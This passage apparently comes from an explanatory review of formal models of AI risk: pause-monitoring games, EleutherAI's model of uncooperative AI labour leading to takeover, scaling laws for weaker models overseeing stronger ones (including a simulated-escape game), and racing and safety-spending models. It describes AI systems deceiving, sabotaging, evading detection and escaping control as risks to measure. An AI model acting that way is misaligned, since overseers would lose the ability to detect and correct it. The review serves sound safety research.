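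Gan uses a simple game to work out when that time becomes too short. Each country values cooperation at 2.5, a race at 1.0 and a successful secret advance at 3.2. Inspectors discover a breach at a rate of m per month, which here means the intensity of monitoring, and each country pays 27 × m for the inspections. If w is the number of months available to respond, they discover the breach in time with probability 1 − e^(−mw). Cheating doesn't pay as long as

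m ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)] / w = 0.383 / w

Neither country will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating, so m can't exceed 1.5/27, or 0.056. Together, the two limits require a response time of at least 6.9 months. At month 18.9, the rival's catch-up time falls below that and voluntary cooperation breaks down, even though the visible gap between the countries hasn't changed.

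| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The leader needs two months to restart its research | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The rival matches the leader's safety research during the pause | 25.5 |
| The rival has as much compute as the leader | Never |
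| Takeoff at full speed lasts 36 months instead of 18 | 19.1 |

Compute growth and the cost of monitoring affect the date most, while the length of takeoff hardly affects it. If the rival's compute didn't grow, its catch-up time would be somewhat longer than 12 months and stay the same throughout the pause, so cooperation would not break down from a shrinking catch-up time. Gan treats compute growth as fixed, so the game doesn't include an agreement that also limits data centre construction.

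The dates depend on national values and monitoring costs that Gan chose for illustration. The game also uses milder risks than the takeoff scenario. With the scenario's own risks, a race is so dangerous that the leader would keep waiting even after a breach, so its threat to restart isn't credible. Safety research makes the threat credible after 6.1 months, and cooperation can then hold only until month 10.4. If the full-speed risk is 25 percent instead of 75, the threat is credible immediately, but cooperation is worth so little that it can hold only until month 0.1.

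The game also assumes that overtaking a paused leader is decisive. In Gan's simulation of a 36-month pause, a rival that cheats from the start overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still finishes takeoff first, in month 39.6. The breach therefore matters only if the rival can exploit its temporary lead. If it can't, the agreement could last longer than the table suggests.

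Deterrence is also a weak standard. The minimum level of monitoring makes cheating unprofitable on average, but inspectors would discover only 32 percent of breaches in time, so a country that cheats anyway would succeed about two times in three. Cutting its chance of success to 10 percent would take about six times as much monitoring, which at the baseline cost is more than either country would pay for, even at the start of the pause.

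## Models in which the speed of AI progress cancels out

The pause calculations depend on what accumulates in a month, whether danger, compute or safety knowledge. *Dynamical models of AI governability*, published in 2026 by David Johnston of EleutherAI, follows the AI labour that goes into building new AI and calculates what share of it resists human oversight at each level of automation, rather than at each date. In the model, fast and slow takeoffs produce the same share at the same level of automation and differ only in when they reach that level.

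If this is right, the disputed growth rate of effective compute affects when a loss of control would happen, but not whether it happens. However, the result depends on an assumption about how quickly developers fix problems, and that assumption implicitly includes a growth rate.

### The parts of the model

EleutherAI calls a model's behaviour uncooperative if it tends to reproduce itself in later models and a sufficiently mature audit would flag it when later applied to the same model. The measure applies to tasks rather than whole models, so one model's labour can be 95 percent cooperative and 5 percent uncooperative.

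The model measures AI labour in the same unit as human labour. EleutherAI calls the point where the two are equal parity. At parity, removing the AI would halve the pace of AI development. Human labour stays fixed, so its share shrinks as AI labour grows.

People and cooperative AI sometimes produce uncooperative labour by accident, through oversights or a poor understanding of what they are building. EleutherAI calls this *leakage*. Uncooperative labour also reproduces itself, because new systems inherit traits from old ones. Let u be the uncooperative share of AI labour, h the ratio of human to AI labour, k the leakage rate and p the rate at which uncooperative labour reproduces itself compared with cooperative labour. If developers have found and fixed a share f of the misbehaviour, the new uncooperative labour per unit of existing AI labour is

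U = (1 − f) × [k × (1 − u + h) + p × u]

The first term in the square brackets is leakage and the second is reproduction. Repair stops the same share of both. EleutherAI assumes that 70 percent of the labour that repair stops is lost, as when a filter discards an output, and that the other 30 percent becomes cooperative, as when a developer retrains a model.

Developers can fix only what they have detected, and detection depends on two stocks:

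detected share = documented problems / (documented problems + difficulty of observation)

People and cooperative AI add to the stock of documented problems. A second stock, the difficulty of observation, grows with automation because larger and more complex systems can go wrong in more ways. Uncooperative labour also adds to it by evading detection. The model measures both stocks per unit of AI labour, so monitoring has to expand along with automation just to keep the detected share constant.

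The repair rate, R, is how fast developers fix documented problems per unit of growth in AI labour. Once the stocks settle, the share of all misbehaviour that developers have fixed, f, equals the detected share multiplied by R/(1 + R). At the central R of 1.27, developers have fixed 56 percent of what they have detected. EleutherAI assumes developers detect half of all misbehaviour today, so f is about 28 percent.

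These parts form a feedback loop. A larger uncooperative share of AI labour means less monitoring and more evasion, so f falls and more uncooperative labour enters the next generation. The share can stabilise or grow until nearly all AI labour is uncooperative, which EleutherAI calls takeover.

### Why the speed of takeoff drops out

Let A be the total amount of AI labour, and N the new labour of both kinds per unit of existing AI labour. Let L(t) stand for everything that sets the overall pace of AI development at time t, such as hardware, money and better methods. Then

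growth of uncooperative labour per month = L(t) × A × U

growth of all AI labour per month = L(t) × A × N

Since u is uncooperative labour divided by A, the quotient rule gives

change in u per month = L(t) × (U − u × N)

EleutherAI then replaces the calendar with a clock that runs on the natural logarithm of A. One unit on this clock is 2.7-fold growth in AI labour, and a doubling is 0.69 units. The clock advances by L(t) × N a month, so dividing by that gives

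change in u per unit of growth = U/N − u

L(t) appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. The full model multiplies the right-hand side by 1.75, because developers retire old systems as new ones arrive. This factor changes how quickly the share settles but not the value it settles at.

The cancellation requires that the split between cooperative and uncooperative labour depend only on the current shares and the state of monitoring. L(t) can rise, fall or jump, as long as every process in the model speeds up or slows down with it. EleutherAI points out that if difficulty of observation accumulated with calendar time instead of with automation, the equations would again depend on the speed of takeoff. Any other process that runs on calendar time would have the same effect, such as a safety review that takes three months however fast AI is improving.

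Speed also matters in ways the equations leave out. EleutherAI holds policy and the division of effort between safety and capability fixed, so nobody in the model reacts to bad news. In reality, a faster takeoff would give governments and developers less time to notice a rising share and respond.

### Results

With every input at its central value, the uncooperative share starts at 5 percent and settles near 25 percent. AI labour reaches parity with human labour after 2.3 doublings, or about a year if it doubles every five months. The share passes 10 percent when AI labour is ten times human labour, about 1.4 years after parity. It passes 20 percent only when AI labour is thousands of times human labour.

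The 25 percent is a share of labour, not a probability of catastrophe. EleutherAI treats any share above 10 percent as high risk, though it describes this threshold as somewhat arbitrary. It also trusts the model less above 10 percent, because a large pool of uncooperative labour might attack oversight directly or alarm developers into moving resources to safety, and the model includes neither possibility.

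EleutherAI's Monte Carlo analysis draws seven inputs at random and follows each run until AI labour has grown by a factor of more than 10^95. In 35 percent of the sampled worlds, the share ends below 10 percent. Most of the bad worlds, where the share ends above 20 percent, cross that level long before the run ends. Half cross it by the time AI labour is about ten times human labour, and a quarter within about five months of parity, but the slowest quarter don't cross it until AI labour is more than 200 times human labour.

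Several single changes would bring the central path below 10 percent.

| Input | Central value | Change that brings the share below 10 percent | Evidence for the central value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage | 0.062 | About half as much | Fitted to an estimate of today's misbehaviour |
| Self-propagation of uncooperative labour | 1.0, equal to cooperative labour | Below 0.7 | General arguments, no measurement |
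| Monitoring | Half of misbehaviour detected | About 3 times as much | Experiments with monitors, and an analogy with cybersecurity |
| Repair rate | 1.27 | About 6 times as fast | Audit scores in five Anthropic model cards |

Faster repair has sharply diminishing returns. Even if developers fixed every problem as soon as they documented it, the share would settle at about 8 percent, because undetected problems would remain. More monitoring raises that limit. Changing only the human inputs, such as the leakage rate of human developers, makes no difference in the long run, because human labour becomes a negligible part of the total.

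EleutherAI's conclusion that safety investment should roughly triple assumes that monitoring grows in proportion to spending. But when EleutherAI applies its model to the AI 2027 scenario, it says safety output could plausibly rise only with the square root of investment. Tripling the monitoring would then take nine times the spending.

### The two inputs that matter most

Leakage and self-propagation have more influence on the outcome than the contest between monitoring and evasion, and both have weak evidence behind them.

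EleutherAI estimates leakage from the misbehaviour that developers observe. OpenAI's monitors, which read models' reasoning in everyday use, found deception in 4.8 percent of cases for o3 and 1.6 percent for the later GPT-5.2. Google DeepMind found sabotage in 2 to 3 percent of simulated coding and research tasks, and in a fraction of a percent when the scenarios were more realistic. EleutherAI uses 2.5 percent as the observed rate. It assumes that developers detect half of all misbehaviour, so it doubles this rate to estimate a true share of 5 percent. It then calculates the leakage rate that would hold the share at about that level.

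Developers could plausibly detect anywhere from 30 to 90 percent of misbehaviour, which would put its true rate between 8.3 and 2.8 percent. Fitted leakage varies less than that because developers who detect more misbehaviour also fix more, so it takes more leakage to explain what remains. If misbehaviour is currently steady, EleutherAI's calibration formula gives a leakage rate of about 0.086 at 30 percent detection and 0.050 at 90 percent. Neither is close to half the central value, the reduction that would rescue the central path. The observed rate of misbehaviour matters more. EleutherAI puts it between 1 and 5 percent, and at 1 percent fitted leakage would fall to about 0.024, less than half the central value.

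The larger problem is that EleutherAI counts all of today's misbehaviour as self-propagating. In *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, a plain-language companion to the model, EleutherAI acknowledges that today's uncooperative traits can't persist without human help, but expects this to change. Counting all misbehaviour now is a crude way to allow for that change. If only a tenth of misbehaviour ever becomes self-propagating, the uncooperative share settles at about 1.5 percent.

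Leakage could also be worse than the central value. EleutherAI holds the rate constant, but more capable systems may pursue broader goals that conflict with oversight more often. The Monte Carlo analysis allows for this by giving 18 percent of draws a leakage rate between 0.22 and 0.95.

There is hardly any evidence on the self-propagation of uncooperative labour. EleutherAI sets it equal to that of cooperative labour, partly because each pool could copy the other's strategy for spreading. The model is extremely sensitive to this number. Solving the equations with the other inputs at their central values shows that an advantage of only 3 to 4 percent for uncooperative labour tips the model from a stable share into takeover.

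The range in the Monte Carlo analysis runs from 0.85 to 1.35, so more than 60 percent of draws lie above that tipping point. The finding that only 35 percent of worlds end well therefore depends considerably on this range. A range centred on 1.0 would have produced more good outcomes, and EleutherAI has no measurement that favours either range.

The constant rates are also optimistic because they leave out fluctuations. For example, a new way for uncooperative behaviour to spread might work until developers block it. Such temporary setbacks raise the risk more than temporary improvements lower it. When EleutherAI lets leakage and self-propagation fluctuate over time, the proportion of worlds that end below 10 percent drops from 35 percent to between 20 and 29 percent, depending on the size of the swings.

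Better measurements could narrow some of these ranges. Developers could keep old models and the records of their work, then audit them again with newer tools. If new audits find more misbehaviour in the same model, the earlier audits missed some. Once new audits stop finding more, the total is probably close to the truth. EleutherAI reports that misbehaviour scores for a given Anthropic model tend to rise from one model card to the next, as the audit improves. This agrees with the projection model's prediction, although the AI systems that judge the behaviour changed at the same time.

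Even without such audits, the trend in observed misbehaviour helps somewhat in predicting the outcome. Overall, 35 percent of sampled worlds end well, compared with 60 percent of those where the observed rate at parity is no higher than today's and 29 percent of those where it is higher. A low observed rate can't establish safety, because every sampled world that ends well has a counterpart that ends badly, and the observed rates of the two stay within two percentage points of each other.

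### Whether speed really drops out

The repair rate R compares two processes that people measure in months. If documented misbehaviour halves every T₁ months and AI labour doubles every T₂ months, then

R = T₂ / T₁

This makes R a relative growth rate in which repair is the safety work. EleutherAI estimates T₁ from the Anthropic model cards, which score successive models on the same audit. The scores fall towards their minimum with a half-life of about four months. If AI labour doubles every five months, R is about 1.27.

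The five-month figure is a compromise between two proxies. The revenue of frontier AI companies suggests about seven months, and the growth of effective compute suggests 3 to 3.6 months. EleutherAI therefore gives a range of 3 to 7 months, which implies values of R from about 0.76 to 1.78. It also reports that lowering R below the central rate leads to takeover in the model. But the Monte Carlo analysis holds R at 1.27 in every draw, so the 35 percent figure does not account for uncertainty about how fast AI labour grows.

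Varying R alone isn't a fair test either, because EleutherAI fits the leakage rate to today's misbehaviour and the fit depends on R. If developers fix problems more slowly, less leakage is enough to explain the same 5 percent of misbehaviour. (A remark in EleutherAI's table of parameters has this backwards, but its formula is clear.) The following table gives the long-run uncooperative share from the model's equations, first with leakage at its published value and then with leakage refitted assuming that the true rate of misbehaviour is currently steady. The half-life stays at about four months throughout.

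| Doubling time of AI labour | Repair rate R | Long-run share, leakage held at 0.062 | Refitted leakage | Long-run share, leakage refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.76 | Takeover | 0.055 | 37% |
| 5 months | 1.27 | 25% | 0.061 | 24% |
| 7 months | 1.78 | 19% | 0.065 | 21% |

Refitting removes the takeover and narrows the range, but the share still nearly doubles from the slowest growth to the fastest. Refitting also lowers the doubling time below which takeover begins, from about 3.1 months with leakage held fixed to about 2.5 months, which corresponds to 28-fold growth a year. That rate is nearly twice the top of EleutherAI's 10- to 15-fold range for effective compute, but within the 10- to 30-fold range that follows from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

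The takeover in the first row is barely past the tipping point. The share would stay at a little over half through an enormous amount of further growth, so the contrast with 37 percent is less stark than it looks.

Someone who thinks EleutherAI has mismeasured the present doubling time should refit leakage so that the model still reproduces today's misbehaviour. But if the doubling time is five months today and shortens later, leakage should stay at its published value, because the present hasn't changed. The claim that speed cancels out matters most when takeoff speeds up, and in that case the doubling time shortens later.

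EleutherAI keeps R constant and so assumes that repair speeds up exactly as much as AI development. If AI labour came to double every month, the half-life of documented misbehaviour would have to fall from four months to about 24 days. If the half-life stayed at four months, R would drop to 0.25, far below the tipping point.

Repair may well speed up, since AI can do some of it. The agents that Chen and colleagues tested found partial fixes for known failures within 48 hours. But developers also have to retrain and test the models and decide whether to release them, and some of these steps may not get faster. EleutherAI lists a constant repair rate as a limitation and notes that human limits on how fast AI systems turn over could break the link with automation.

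EleutherAI's analysis of AI 2027 also treats speed as important. In one branch of that scenario, a developer with badly misaligned AI slows down and puts far more effort into safety. EleutherAI represents the misalignment with a leakage rate of 0.9 and finds that monitoring and repair must both become 30 times as productive, relative to AI progress, to keep the uncooperative share just above 10 percent. It attributes a factor of ten to the slowdown, because each unit of AI progress then takes ten times as long, and another factor of about three to a tenfold increase in safety investment, under the square-root assumption. The slowdown would contribute nothing if monitoring and repair slowed down equally.

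For the central path, a sixfold slowdown, with AI labour doubling every 30 months, would have the same effect as sixfold faster repair, provided that the half-life stayed at four months. If AI does most of the repair, however, slowing AI down would slow repair too, and the benefit would shrink. How much a slowdown helps therefore depends on how much of the safety work proceeds at a pace independent of AI progress.

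A full test would draw the doubling time and the half-life separately in each Monte Carlo run. At a doubling time of five months, R ranges from 1.1 to 2.0 across the five model cards, which corresponds to half-lives of 4.5 to 2.5 months. Varying the doubling time as well widens the range of R to between 0.66 and 2.8. The test would refit leakage for each draw, including the range from which EleutherAI samples future leakage. It would also reconvert other quantities measured in calendar time, such as the trend in misbehaviour, the rate at which new systems replace old ones, and the rule that excludes worlds where the detected share is changing by more than 10 percentage points a year. It would also let repair speed up by less than AI development does.

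As a rough guide, the long-run share in the refitted equations runs from 17 percent to about half when R varies over the wider range and the other inputs stay at their central values. Varying speed alone within that range therefore doesn't bring the central path below the 10 percent line or, after refitting, cause takeover, but it greatly changes how far above the line the path settles.

### Oversight and the capability gap

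EleutherAI summarises the balance between evasion and monitoring in a single number. It sets this number at 2, in favour of evasion, but without strong evidence for that value. Researchers can test part of this directly by having a weaker model supervise a stronger one. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how the chance of successful supervision changes with the capability gap between the two models.

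They used four games in which one language model plays an overseer and another tries to defeat it. In the party game Mafia, villagers try to identify a hidden opponent. In a debate, a judge decides which of two debaters is right. The other two games involve finding a hidden flaw in a program and stopping a simulated AI from escaping a company's control. Engels and colleagues gave each model separate ratings as overseer and as opponent in each game. The ratings use the Elo system from chess, in which

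chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

where d is the opponent's rating minus the overseer's. Equal players each win half the time, and an overseer 400 points behind wins 9 percent of the time.

Engels and colleagues then compared these game ratings with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two answers is better. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rise in a straight line, and level off once the model plays as well as anyone can. In the four oversight games, they fitted simpler versions of this curve where the data didn't show every stage.

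The slopes of these lines differ widely. In debate, the overseer gets better as its general ability rises, while the debaters' ratings stay constant. The same is roughly true of the simulated escape. In the programming game, the overseer hardly improves. Its opponent improves quickly, mainly because stronger models write more flaws that work rather than flaws that are harder to spot.

This complicates the idea that only relative progress matters. Suppose, for illustration, that each point of general ability is worth 0.8 game points to the overseer and 0.4 to its opponent. If they start with even odds and both gain 500 points of general ability, the overseer then wins 76 percent of the time. If the two values are swapped, it wins only 24 percent. Equal progress leaves the odds unchanged only if both sides benefit equally from it, so a single constant for evasion against monitoring is unlikely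 to suit every kind of oversight.

Engels and colleagues also modelled supervision in steps, where a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still, and every step has to succeed. With the best number of steps and a total gap of 400 general points, the estimated chance of success is 9.4 percent for the simulated escape, 10.0 percent for the programming game, 13.5 percent for Mafia and 51.7 percent for debate. A debate judge who guessed at random would be right half the time, which makes the debate figure less encouraging. The chance of success generally falls further as the gap grows.

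These percentages are extrapolations from the fitted lines. The experiments tested only single steps, and real steps might not be independent, since one mistake could carry over to the next. Engels and colleagues also told the models to act as opponents instead of training them to do so, and a general rating based on people's votes is an imperfect measure of capability. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about the actual chance of controlling a powerful AI. The finding that a wider capability gap generally makes oversight harder is better supported. Modellers can use it to connect capability growth to risk, because if the strongest AI improves faster than the AI that people trust to supervise it, the gap widens and the chance of failure rises.

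Speed enters separately when developers have to repeat the whole exercise. If each round of oversight fails with probability P, and rounds take place every τ months, Engels and colleagues calculate that people have an even chance of keeping control for

half-life of control = τ × ln(1/2) / ln(1 − P)

At a failure rate P of 10 percent per round, the half-life is 6.6 rounds, which is 3.3 years with a round every six months and about 1.6 years with a round every three months. As long as P stays the same, doubling the pace halves the half-life in years but doesn't change it in rounds. If a shorter interval also leaves less time to test each model, P rises and people lose control after fewer rounds on average.

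## Models in which competitors choose the growth rates

EleutherAI's model keeps the division of effort between capability and safety fixed, no matter how bad the results become. Companies and governments choose that division while watching their rivals, so it is risky to treat the two growth rates as separate inputs. Cheaper chips speed up capability research, but they may also make a firm willing to spend a larger share of its budget on safety. A breakthrough in safety research may lead every firm to develop AI faster.

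### What firms do with more resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides a limited budget between speed and safety. Speed raises its chance of building AGI first, while safety lowers the chance that its AGI causes a catastrophe. The pace of development and the level of safety are results of the model, whose inputs include the number of firms and each firm's resources.

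A firm that moves money from speed to safety makes its own system less dangerous but gives its rivals a better chance of winning. If more firms divide the same total resources, they put a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and carries more risk. Firms may race even when they expect AGI to leave them worse off. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains that a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

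In a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but the effect on risk depends on the number of firms. Above a critical number, firms expect to lose from AGI. Extra resources lower the risk on arrival if there are fewer firms than this and raise it if there are more.

A simplified version of the game, built here for illustration, shows why. Suppose that the winner gains V if its AGI is safe, that every firm loses L in a catastrophe, and that the probability of catastrophe on arrival is p. With N identical firms, each expects to gain

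(1 − p) × V / N − p × L

and the effect of resources on risk changes sign where this equals zero. When firms expect a gain, waiting costs them something, which is a reason to hurry. Extra resources shorten the wait, so that reason weakens and firms shift towards safety. When firms expect a loss, they welcome delay because it postpones the loss. Extra resources shorten the delay, so firms have less reason to hold back.

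As a numerical example, suppose V equals L and the risk equals the share of a firm's budget spent on speed. Firms discount the future at 10 percent a year, and a firm working alone would take ten years on average to reach AGI if it spent its whole budget on speed. The table shows what happens when every firm's resources grow tenfold.

| Number of firms | Expected gain from AGI | Average years to arrival | Risk on arrival |
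|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Positive | 21 → 2.3 | 23.9% → 21.4% |
| 3 | Zero | 13 → 1.3 | 25% → 25% |
| 5 | Negative | 7.5 → 0.7 | 26.7% → 28.2% |

The critical number of firms in this example is 2 + V/L, where V is the prize and L is the loss. It is three when the prize equals the loss and 12 when the prize is ten times the loss, so the sign depends on how much firms value winning relative to avoiding a catastrophe. The number of firms affects risk more than resources do. If the firms divide a fixed total of resources, equal to what one firm has after the tenfold increase, the risk is 14.5 percent with one firm, 22.1 percent with two and 27.3 percent with five.

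A model with fixed growth rates can't produce the result in the first row of the table, where faster arrival comes with lower risk. That result suggests that limiting compute could backfire in an industry with few firms. Dziuda suggests combining limits on the number of competitors with support for those that remain, so that they can afford both safety and capability.

### Whether greater danger slows a race

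*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models rivals who choose when to deploy AGI, and finds that a worse potential catastrophe doesn't deter them from deploying. Because the catastrophe would hit all of them, its cost appears in every rival's payoff and cancels when a rival compares deploying now with waiting. This is plausible if someone else would deploy an equally dangerous system moments later. But the cost no longer cancels if a firm that waits can make the eventual system safer.

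*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose their speed at every moment, from a complete pause to a maximum, while safety research steadily raises the level of capability that is safe. A disaster can happen only when the more advanced firm is above that level, and becomes more likely the further above it the firm is. The model takes the growth of safety as an input and derives the growth of capability from the firms' choices.

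In one pattern of behaviour the model supports, firms with equally advanced technology pause when they are slightly above the safe level and race when they are far above it. Pausing is easier to sustain when safety progress is faster, the hazard is higher or the firms are more patient. But under a linear hazard, both firms may still race at full speed even if safety advances almost as fast as they can. The relative growth rate therefore doesn't determine the outcome, because firms with the same technology and safety research can pause or race depending on whether each expects the other to race.

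### The pace of three racing labs

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) adds a race among three labs to the 18-month takeoff scenario. Compute growth is still an input, but each lab chooses what share of its compute goes to capability research, and the pace of capability growth follows from those choices.

A lab that slows down reduces the danger for all three labs but counts only its own share of the benefit. It also gives up some of its chance of winning a commercial prize. The race settles at the speed where one more month of delay would lower cumulative hazard by

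N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly a lead affects the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's final value. With Gan's values, this is 8.3 percent a month, of which the contest for the prize supplies 7.5. A rule that sets one research share for all the labs would keep slowing them until another month saved only r, or 0.25 percent.

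| Who sets the pace | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three labs, speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

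Gan chooses κ so that three labs settle on a 50 percent research share, so the 18-month takeoff is not a prediction, and the other rows follow from the same choice. The common rule cuts the research share about 800-fold but makes takeoff less than four times as long, because installed compute grows nearly 3,000-fold in 69 months. Even a very strict limit on the research share can't hold back progress for long if compute keeps doubling twice a year.

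When the full-speed risk is 75 percent, the contest matters more than the labs' neglect of the danger to one another, but its exact contribution depends on the order in which Gan removes the two causes. Removing the contest closes 91 percent of the gap in catastrophe probability between the race and the common rule if it is removed first, and 39 percent if it is removed second. Neither figure is the correct one, because the two causes multiply each other. Their average is 65 percent. When the full-speed risk is 25 percent, the average falls to 44 percent, and the neglect of shared danger becomes the larger cause.

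Gan also varies the productivity of safety research without refitting the models' dangers, which directly tests whether the two growth rates can vary independently.

| Productivity of safety research | Risk if research stays at 50% | Research share chosen by racing labs | Risk when labs race | Risk under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 times as assumed | 86% | 95% | 89% | 7.4% |
| As assumed | 75% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
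| 1.25 times | 63% | 61% | 66% | 4.9% |
| 1.5 times | 51% | 78% | 59% | 4.3% |
| 2 times | 32% | 95% | 44% | 3.5% |

When safety research becomes more productive, the labs speed up, which cancels 26 to 34 percent of the reduction in risk. They also speed up when it becomes less productive, because delay is worth most to them at intermediate productivity. They learn little from an extra month when safety research achieves little, and they have little danger left to remove when it achieves a lot. In the 1.5-times row, the risk falls 16 points, but a projection that raised safety growth and left capability growth alone would show a fall of 24, overstating the benefit by roughly half.

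Requiring more safety work has a similar side effect. If every lab has to spend 25 percent of its compute on safety, racing labs spend all the rest on capability research, and the risk falls to 54 percent instead of the roughly 46 percent it would reach if the share spent on capability research stayed the same. Gan applies this result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed, so in the model the labs have as much reason to race as before.

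The two models differ on whether one careful firm would slow the others. According to the University of Chicago, a firm that credibly commits to caution should lead its competitors to slow down too. In Gan's model, if one lab alone adopts the tiny research share set by the common rule, its rivals cut their own shares only from 50 to 35 percent. The risk falls to 57 percent, a drop a little over a quarter as large as when the rule binds everyone. If the lab makes only a small cut, its rivals slow down when the prize is large compared with what a lab keeps without winning, and speed up when it is small.

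The models also differ in how new entrants affect total resources. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, more firms share a fixed pool, while in Gan's, each new lab brings its own compute. For the main results, Gan assumes that the industry's danger at a given research share does not depend on the number of labs. If each lab instead adds its own danger, labs may choose a slower pace as their number grows, but total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, with up to five labs.

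Cutting the prize from half to a quarter of the industry's final value lowers the research share to 8.4 percent and the risk to 49 percent. Publishing every capability finding immediately would remove the incentive to race because no lab could get ahead, but real releases come late and also reach foreign rivals. The calibration fails if takeoff at full speed lasts less than about 13 months or carries a risk below about 12 percent, because no value of κ then makes labs settle on a 50 percent share. The model's labs also choose their share once and never react to news, unlike the firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*.

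### When faster growth lowers total risk

Economists also use models in which a planner decides how much a society should spend on safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use one to ask whether faster technological growth makes an existential catastrophe more likely. They treat growth as an input and the planner's safety spending as a result. They argue that stopping growth isn't safe if dangerous technologies already exist, because society would remain exposed to them indefinitely.

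As with state hazard, faster progress reduces this exposure by shortening the time at each level of technology. Danger that comes from the advance itself can reverse the effect. Suppose that existing technology carries a hazard of s a year and that growth at rate g adds c × g², so the added danger rises more than proportionally with speed. The cumulative hazard for each 2.7-fold improvement in technology is then

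s/g + c × g

which is lowest at g = √(s/c). If s is 0.1 percent a year and growth of 2 percent adds another 0.01 percent a year, the safest growth rate is 6.3 percent. At that rate, each 2.7-fold improvement carries a cumulative hazard of 3.2 percent. It is 5.5 percent when technology grows 2 percent a year, because society waits too long among existing dangers, and also 5.5 percent at 20 percent growth, because the advance itself has become too dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the risk-minimising rate is typically positive and may easily be high.

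Trammell and Aschenbrenner also favour growth because it makes people richer. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival becomes more valuable. If the benefit of another dollar falls with the square of income, as economists often assume, someone twice as rich loses only a quarter as much welfare from each dollar spent on safety. Under good policy, risk therefore rises while technology is new and society is poor, then falls as society can afford more protection, and faster growth brings that fall sooner. The two call this pattern an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar hypothesis about inequality and income.

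Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that the argument fails if policy is bad enough or if acceleration adds enough danger directly. Competition can lead to bad policy. Firms in the racing models count only their own losses, whereas the planner counts everyone's, so greater wealth needn't lead the firms to spend more on safety. Faster growth in AI compute alone, rather than in all technology, could also bring forward the dangers of AI before society is rich enough, or protective technology good enough, to deal with them.

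### How much a planner would spend

In a 2024 paper, the economist Charles Jones asked what risk of extinction people should accept if AI raised economic growth to 10 percent a year. The answer depends much more on what AI does for health than on the growth rate. Suppose people have 40 years left, value each year at 4.5 times their annual consumption, and benefit less from each dollar as they get richer, according to the square rule above. They would accept a risk of about 8 percent to raise growth from 2 percent to 10 percent, and only about 10 percent to raise it to 20 percent. If AI instead doubled their remaining years, they would accept a 50 percent risk even with no gain in income.

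Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that people will build AI and asks how much a society should then spend on safety. Income growth is an input, and the share spent on safety is the result. The risk equation can be written as

risk = δ₀ × [1 − φ + φ × (1 − ξ)^Z]

where δ₀ is the risk without any safety spending, φ is the share of it that spending could remove, and Z is total spending, measured in years of GDP. The effectiveness of spending, ξ, is the fraction of the removable risk that one year's GDP would eliminate. Jones sets it at 0.5 and considers values from 0 to 0.99. This range is an assumption.

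At the central values, the starting risk is 1 percent, spending can remove half of it, and society has ten years before the danger arrives. The best plan under these assumptions is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year, or 8.3 percent if the starting risk is half as large. An investment newsletter, *preventing the terminator scenario*, lists further results from the paper. The best level of spending is 5.9 percent if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, and 29.5 percent if society also values future generations.

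Jones varies the inputs in a Monte Carlo analysis. The starting risk ranges from 0 to 2 percent, the share of it that can be removed from 0 to 1, and the time available from 5 to 20 years, while the value of life varies by up to half in either direction. Optimal spending averages more than 8 percent of GDP, and spending at least 1 percent is worthwhile in most cases. Solving the equations over the same ranges gives an optimum of zero in roughly a third of cases, mainly where the risk is low or spending is ineffective. At the central values, spending anything is worthwhile only if spending a year's GDP would remove at least 15 percent of the removable risk.

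The March 2025 version of the paper appears to understate the cost of safety. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years of income. By the paper's figures, removing all of the removable risk is worth only about 0.6 years of income, so the plan costs more than it could gain. The model seems to count ten years of spending as if it were one year's. The table shows how the best level of spending changes if the model counts the full cost.

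| Starting risk | Best spending, published equation | Best spending, full ten-year cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.3% of GDP | None |
| 1% | 15.8% | None |
| 2% | 23% | None |
| 5% | 33% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 40% | 15.8% |

With the full cost, selfish reasons alone justify spending at the central values only if the starting risk exceeds about 2.4 percent. Most cases in the Monte Carlo analysis would also have no spending. The argument for large spending still holds at higher risks, such as the 5 to 10 percent that Jones cites as the median estimates in a survey of AI researchers. It would also be stronger if society valued future generations.

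Jones's risk equation doesn't include compute growth, but a modeller could represent faster growth by shortening the time available. The planner would then spend faster. With a 10 percent starting risk and the full cost counted, halving the time from ten years to five raises the best level of spending from 16 to 28 percent of GDP, while the remaining risk rises only from 6.7 to 6.9 percent. This small increase depends on the assumption that the same total spending achieves as much in five years as in ten. If safety researchers need calendar time, for instance to study successive models, extra spending would make up for less of the lost time.

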